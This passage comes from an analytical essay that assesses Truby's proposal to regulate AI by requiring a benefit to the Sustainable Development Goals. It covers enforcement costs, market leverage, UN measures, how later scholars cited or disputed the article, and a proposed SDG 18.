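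The verdict then depends on how the auditor reads "a clear benefit". If a single benefit is enough, the app passes, but so would almost any useful product, because the goals include economic growth and innovation. If harm to any target disqualifies a product, the app may fail, and so may much of what the economy produces. If the benefits must outweigh the harms, the auditor has to decide how many new borrowers make up for a million dollars sent abroad. The article doesn't define a pass mark, and it gives no weights, no procedure for choosing them and no body to settle disputes.

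Truby could reply that law often relies on vague terms such as "reasonable care", which courts gradually make more precise. Courts would find this harder with the SDGs, because a judge can compare a driver's conduct with that of other drivers but has no comparable body of ordinary practice for trading one SDG target against another. A developer would also have to design and finance a product before knowing whether a court would accept the trade-off.

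No country appears to have adopted such a requirement. The laws of the EU, Peru and Vietnam do not require an AI system to benefit the SDGs before it can be sold. A narrower rule would be easier to apply. Governments could require developers to state which targets they expect their system to help or harm and to give their evidence, and could require proof of a benefit only for systems paid for with public money.

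### Programmers and enforcement software

Truby wants programmers to qualify through courses or tests on bias and inclusion, much as engineers and doctors must before they practise. Because companies often outsource coding to developing countries, he would make the company selling the product responsible for checking its contractors' standards.

The closest EU rule, in the AI Act, is much weaker, and legislators have already softened it. It originally required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. Since July 2026, companies have only had to "take measures to support" that understanding and need not guarantee any individual's level of knowledge. The EU made the change partly to reduce the burden on smaller firms, which would also struggle to pay for certificates. Training might still help with one problem, because a short course could show developers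 like those Smith interviewed why a "gender blind" model can disadvantage women.

The closest law again offers little support for Truby's proposals on anti-money-laundering software. *Annex III* exempts systems that detect financial fraud from the high-risk category for credit scoring. One reason to treat such software differently is that a bank that explains why it flagged a customer may be warning a criminal. Truby's wish for transparent AI therefore conflicts with his wish to keep detection methods from criminals. The shutdown safeguard is also risky, because if any sign of hacking takes the software offline, launderers could stage an attack and move their money while it is down. An agency would need a backup system before installing such a switch.

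### Import limits and market size

Truby argues that a country can act alone by refusing AI that breaks its rules. He says that if the EU did so, the prospect of losing more than 500 million consumers would push developers everywhere to comply, much as European emissions standards influence carmakers abroad. That figure was out of date when the article appeared in February 2020, because the UK had left the EU a few weeks earlier, which reduced the total to roughly 450 million. The argument still holds with the lower figure. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU and gives importers their own duties.

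For a smaller country the calculation may come out differently. A company that cares only about profit will comply if

m × N > F

where m is the profit it expects from each customer, N the number of customers it would lose by leaving and F the cost of meeting the rules. If the invented lending app earns $2 per customer and compliance costs $10 million, the company needs at least five million customers to make compliance worthwhile. A country with one million customers would lose the app, and people without bank accounts might lose their only source of formal credit.

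Regional blocs could address this problem. Ten such countries with a single shared rule would offer ten million customers and $20 million in profit, enough to justify the cost. The African Union has 55 member states and about 1.5 billion people, but its 2024 continental AI strategy is not binding, and its convention on cybersecurity and data protection, adopted in 2014, came into force only in 2023. Members of a bloc also have to agree on what to require, which would be especially difficult if the rule required AI to benefit the SDGs without defining how much benefit is enough.

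Poorer countries are unlikely to benefit much from the EU's rules in the meantime. A carmaker can sell the same low-emission car in many countries, but a lender has to fit its credit model to local borrowers. A company that lends only in Africa and Asia has no reason to meet European standards. Even for a company that does meet them, a finding that its model is fair in Germany would be weak evidence that it is fair to women in Kenya.

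Countries with far fewer people than the EU can also have leverage over companies. Kenya began to require licences for digital lenders in 2022, and Google then asked loan apps in its Kenyan store to prove that they had one. The Kenyan market matters a great deal to companies that specialise in lending there. A licence to lend is also easier to enforce than a border control on software, because software can enter a country online without passing through customs.

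### Common standards at the UN

Truby wants the UN to adopt measures that all countries committed to the SDGs would write into national law. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, as United Nations University reports. In September 2024 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles for digital technology. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern AI.

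None of these can impose duties on a developer or make a state pass a law. They could still help countries with few specialists, which might use the panel's assessments instead of producing their own. Political support is uncertain because the United States, which introduced the 2024 resolution, now opposes the SDG framework. Truby's later work also has a more modest aim than compulsory UN standards. It uses the SDGs as a "soft-law vehicle", according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *Hybrid Global Governance for Responsible and Inclusive Artificial Intelligence*.

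### Cost and the shortage of regulators

Truby promises that regulation need not be a "bureaucratic nightmare" but gives no estimate of its cost. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Five years later the European Union conceded that the burden was "heavier than expected", which it attributed to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. In response, it simplified paperwork for small firms and lowered the maximum fines for some medium-sized ones.

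Fixed costs of this kind favour large companies. A €10,000 expense comes to €2 per customer for a local lender with 5,000 customers, but less than a fifth of a cent for Tala, which has more than 6 million. Uniform rules could therefore strengthen the foreign companies whose dominance Truby fears, unless small lenders get exemptions or free tools.

The shortage of regulators may be the bigger obstacle. EU governments struggled to set up their authorities on time, and New York's agency missed most of the possible violations that state auditors found. A developing country with a handful of specialists could not continually audit every AI system for bias, security, explainability and effects on the 169 SDG targets. It could start with its central bank, which may already license lenders and could require them to report approval and repayment rates for women and men. These figures are still missing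 for most phone-based lenders, though they would not settle every question of fairness.

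## How later authors have used and disputed the article

EconPapers, an online index of economics research, listed 22 citations of Truby's article on a page last updated on 27 January 2026. The index counts only works in its own database, so the true total is probably higher. It probably misses computer science workshop papers and UN agency reports, and the article has been cited in both.

A citation count also gives every citation equal weight, whether the citing author accepts the article's argument, rejects it or only borrows a figure. Four works published between 2021 and 2024 show how much these uses differ, but they are too few to represent the other works that cite the article.

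### What four works take from the article

*Artificial intelligence and the social dimension of sustainable development* (Malmio, 2024) is a scoping review, which maps the topics that a body of research covers. It sorts 62 articles and eleven reports on AI, social sustainability and security into six themes, such as economic security and "sociotechnical harms". Appendix 1 lists Truby's article as number 55, which shows that Malmio found it relevant but not that Malmio agrees with it. The list includes one article twice, as numbers 19 and 48. Only four of the 61 distinct articles have "governing" or "regulating" in their titles, which suggests that few articles in this literature focus on regulation, though titles are a rough guide.

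The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, cites the article in passing, in a way that runs against its main message. Under the goal on poverty in its *AI for Good Impact Report* (2024), ITU writes that AI can make finance more efficient and so more accessible to the 1.7 billion adults without financial services, citing Truby's article. Truby does describe that benefit, but mainly to explain what biased lending models could put at risk. The figure was also old by then, because Truby had taken it from an April 2018 World Bank press release. On the same page, ITU warns that ownership of AI could create monopolies and asks governments to consider new ways of sharing value in their legislation. This is close to Truby's concern about profits, but it is much less than a duty on every developer.

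Sætra (2021), in *AI in Context and the Sustainable Development Goals*, writes that Truby "partly conflates AI and all things digital" by including better access to banking through mobile phones in a discussion of AI. Sætra does not credit AI with a benefit if a device or app could easily provide it without AI. The criticism is fair, since mobile money does not depend on AI.

Sætra applies the test less strictly to harms. The same article cites Truby for the complaint that Western ownership of start-ups in poorer countries amounts to "a form of new colonialism". Such ownership, like Jumia's foreign ownership, does not depend on AI, so the complaint should fail the test too.

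The second source that Sætra gives for the complaint, a 2016 book edited by Müller, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, is also questionable. Truby also credits the complaint to a 2016 work by Müller, but Truby's notes include a 2019 *Financial Times* article headlined "Are tech companies Africa's new colonialists?", which is a much more likely origin. Sætra may have copied a faulty reference from Truby, in which case two citations rest on one newspaper story.

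The strongest support comes from Theodorou, Nieves and Dignum (2022), in *Good AI for Good*. They examined ten AI strategies and guidelines, eight from national governments (four of them Nordic) and two from international bodies. They searched these for 131 words and phrases connected with the SDGs, drawn from the names of the goals and a thesaurus, and found 74. Denmark's strategy touched on 15 of the 17 goals, while Sweden's and the UK's touched on nine. None of the ten documents directly addressed the goal on gender equality.

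The vocabulary makes these comparisons shaky. The synonyms for the gender goal include "suffragette", which is unlikely to appear in an AI strategy, whereas those for the growth goal include more common words such as "business" and "trade". The method also counts words without checking how a document uses them, as Theodorou and colleagues acknowledge. Nine of the ten documents date from 2019 or earlier, so the results cannot show whether governments took notice of Truby's 2020 article.

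Theodorou and colleagues value the SDGs because the goals come with specific targets. An organisation can easily claim to respect "fairness", so they hope that tying such values to the SDGs would produce checkable requirements. They quote Truby's statement that countries could refuse technology that conflicts with SDG principles. They then go "a step further", arguing that if nobody can ensure that a system will have a net positive effect on society, the most sustainable choice is not to develop or deploy it.

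This differs from Truby's proposal in two ways. A net positive effect is a clearer standard than "a clear benefit" because it requires someone to subtract the harms. It also settles what to do under uncertainty, since the developer must hold back unless the balance is known to be good. That is close to the strict precautionary principle and would be very demanding in practice. A lender entering a new country, for example, rarely knows how its loans will affect people there until it has made some. Theodorou and colleagues do not explain how to calculate the balance, so their standard has the same main difficulty as the SDG-benefit requirement. Dignum also co-wrote the assessment by Vinuesa and colleagues on which Truby relied, so this support is not wholly independent.

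Both Sætra and Theodorou et al. discuss Truby's article more closely than ITU does, but each takes up only a point or two. Sætra criticizes the choice of examples, and Theodorou et al. quote a passage on the right of states to refuse technology. Neither tests the prediction of a public backlash, on which Truby's case for early rules partly depends.

### Rules for particular uses

Goh and Vinuesa do not cite Truby, but they share some of his worries. They too use the Cambridge Analytica scandal as a warning, in their case that policymakers should "think twice" about technology companies' lobbying against regulation. They also want the social, economic and environmental effects of each AI application to be assessed. Unlike Truby, they want the law to cover concrete applications, because they think such rules are easier to enforce and leave more room for research.

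Their examples of what needs control include citizen scores, deepfakes and autonomous weapons. A legislature can define a citizen score, ban it and set a penalty, but it would have much more trouble defining a failure to benefit the SDGs. Truby's cases also support the narrower approach, because anti-money-laundering software needs protection from thieves while a credit model needs checks for bias.

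Rules for particular uses can't cover a use that legislators haven't thought of. The EU, for example, banned "nudification" systems only after they had caused harm. A general duty would apply to a new kind of product from its first day on sale, which is what Truby wants from pre-emptive regulation.

### Effects beyond a single product

Sætra's broader argument raises a different problem for the SDG-benefit requirement. Sætra treats AI as part of a "sociotechnical system", meaning the technology together with the companies, markets and political institutions around it. AI's effects can differ by level, so it may raise growth in a country (the meso level) while increasing inequality among its people (micro) and between it and other countries (macro). Someone who examines only one successful project will miss both effects on inequality.

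Sætra also separates direct effects from indirect ones. AI may affect innovation and growth directly, but in Sætra's view it affects poverty almost entirely through growth. Suppose AI raises a country's income by $1 billion and the government spends the money on food for poor families. An assessor could count the same $1 billion three times, as a benefit under growth, poverty and hunger. Sætra accuses Vinuesa and colleagues of overstating AI's benefits in this way.

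A company could use the same trick under Truby's proposal. It could list one benefit under several targets, while harms caused by many companies together would not appear in any one company's assessment. An auditor can examine a lending model's approval rates, but cannot hold a single lender responsible for the concentration of data and computing power in a few countries. Competition law or tax policy would address that concentration more directly.

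Sætra also points out that the goals do not adequately cover privacy or personal freedom unless a violation leads to unjust or discriminatory results. A system that violated everyone's privacy equally could therefore pass an SDG test. This is a problem for Truby, whose main reason for distrusting Big Tech is a privacy scandal. The OECD AI Principles, which he also wants in law, would cover some of this gap, so the SDG-benefit requirement would have to add to other protections rather than replace them.

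Sætra's account is a theoretical analysis by a single author, who calls the framework "tentative" and accepts that nobody can find evidence for every indirect, long-term effect. It gives good reasons to look for harms that a project-by-project count would miss, but it does not measure them or establish that the harms outweigh the benefits.

### When companies offer the benefit

A company can also use a real benefit to win business. Iazzolino and Stremlau (2024), in *AI for social good and the corporate capture of global development*, argue that Big Tech uses the language of "AI for social good" to gain influence over development policy and find new sources of profit. They draw on more than 30 interviews with aid donors, policymakers, humanitarian workers and technology executives, conducted between 2017 and 2022 in Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa, and remotely with people in the US and Europe.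 Their opening survey of work on AI and the SDGs cites Vinuesa and colleagues but not Truby.

One interviewee from a large technology company described how the process might work. The company offers to help a government forecast floods from satellite images, which no government is likely to refuse. Once the forecasts prove useful, the company can sell the government its cloud services, which the government may come to depend on. In another case, the Danish Refugee Council worked with IBM to predict where people would flee within or from Myanmar and Afghanistan. A project manager said IBM took part partly to learn how to improve its model.

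Flood forecasting would easily pass Truby's test, because target 13.1 is about resilience to climate-related disasters. The SDG-benefit requirement might then give an official endorsement to the companies Truby trusts least. They can afford to run a showcase project and document its benefits, while a small local competitor may struggle to do either.

This objection is strong against a test that requires only a benefit, but it does not show that the projects are bad. A flood warning can save lives even if the company hopes to sell something later, and many suppliers give free samples for the same reason. A government could limit its dependence by insisting on the right to move its data and models to another supplier. The flood story also illustrates what a company could do rather than describing a particular contract. Iazzolino and Stremlau's interviews show that people in the industry recognise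 the strategy, but they cannot show how often governments end up paying more or losing control.

Their work supports Truby's claim that foreign companies hold most of the data and power. Most African technology companies without their own AI specialists rent AI services from companies such as Microsoft, Google and IBM, so even a successful local start-up may send part of its income abroad. This is a better example than Jumia or Uber because the companies are paying for AI itself.

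Iazzolino and Stremlau are less hopeful about audits because they think most countries in the Global South may lack the power to enforce them. They point instead to governments that have tried to take more control of data. Nigeria, Rwanda, Ethiopia and Senegal have put digital sovereignty on the political agenda, and some countries now require companies to store certain data locally or pay for public AI research centres. But independence is hard to achieve. Masakhane, one of the organisations they name as working to "decolonise" AI, receives money from Google's parent company.

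United Nations University views AI more favourably in its 2026 article, and describes the technology's ability to forecast floods and model the spread of disease as "genuine". The capable public institutions that the university calls for could negotiate a good contract for the flood forecasts. They would also be better able to run Truby's audits, so the two approaches are compatible.

### Truby's later work and a proposed SDG 18

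Truby also wrote about AI regulation in banking in 2020 and about regulatory sandboxes in 2022. In a sandbox, companies test products under a regulator's supervision before selling them more widely. This fits Truby's aim, in the article on the Sustainable Development Goals, of acting before serious harm occurs. It also answers one objection to early rules, because the regulator can learn how a product behaves before writing permanent requirements. In a sandbox for phone-based lenders, for example, the regulator could compare repayment by women and men during a limited trial.

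In 2025 Truby, Zaidan, Ibrahim and Hoppe proposed an eighteenth SDG, on responsible and inclusive AI governance. According to the NUS Centre for International Law, where Truby now works, the proposal combines approaches to international governance based on principles, rights, risks and ethics. It presents the SDGs as a politically feasible form of soft law, norms that states agree to but are not legally required to follow.

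The Montreal Statement on Sustainability in the Digital Age had already called for an SDG 18, named "Digital Technologies Serving People and the Planet", and Goh and Vinuesa endorsed the goal in 2021. It would cover digital technology in general, whereas the 2025 proposal concentrates on how countries govern AI. Goh and Vinuesa could support such a broad goal while opposing broad regulation because a goal gives governments a direction and lets them write the detailed rules.

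In 2020, Truby wanted the existing SDGs to serve as a legal standard for AI products, and a developer who failed to meet it could lose access to a market. The 2025 proposal for an SDG 18 would instead make good governance of AI a goal for states. A lender with a biased model would face no penalty under that goal unless its own country passed a law.

Truby's 2020 case against voluntary standards therefore also applies to the new proposal, but less strongly. That case was about companies, which may lose money by following a standard that their competitors ignore. Governments have other reasons to act, including pressure from voters and other states. A new goal could also be a first step towards the common UN standards that Truby wanted in 2020.

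Even a non-binding goal needs political agreement, and US opposition to the SDGs would make that agreement harder to reach. If an SDG 18 were adopted now, governments would also have little time to meet it before 2030, so the proposal makes more sense as part of whatever follows the current goals.
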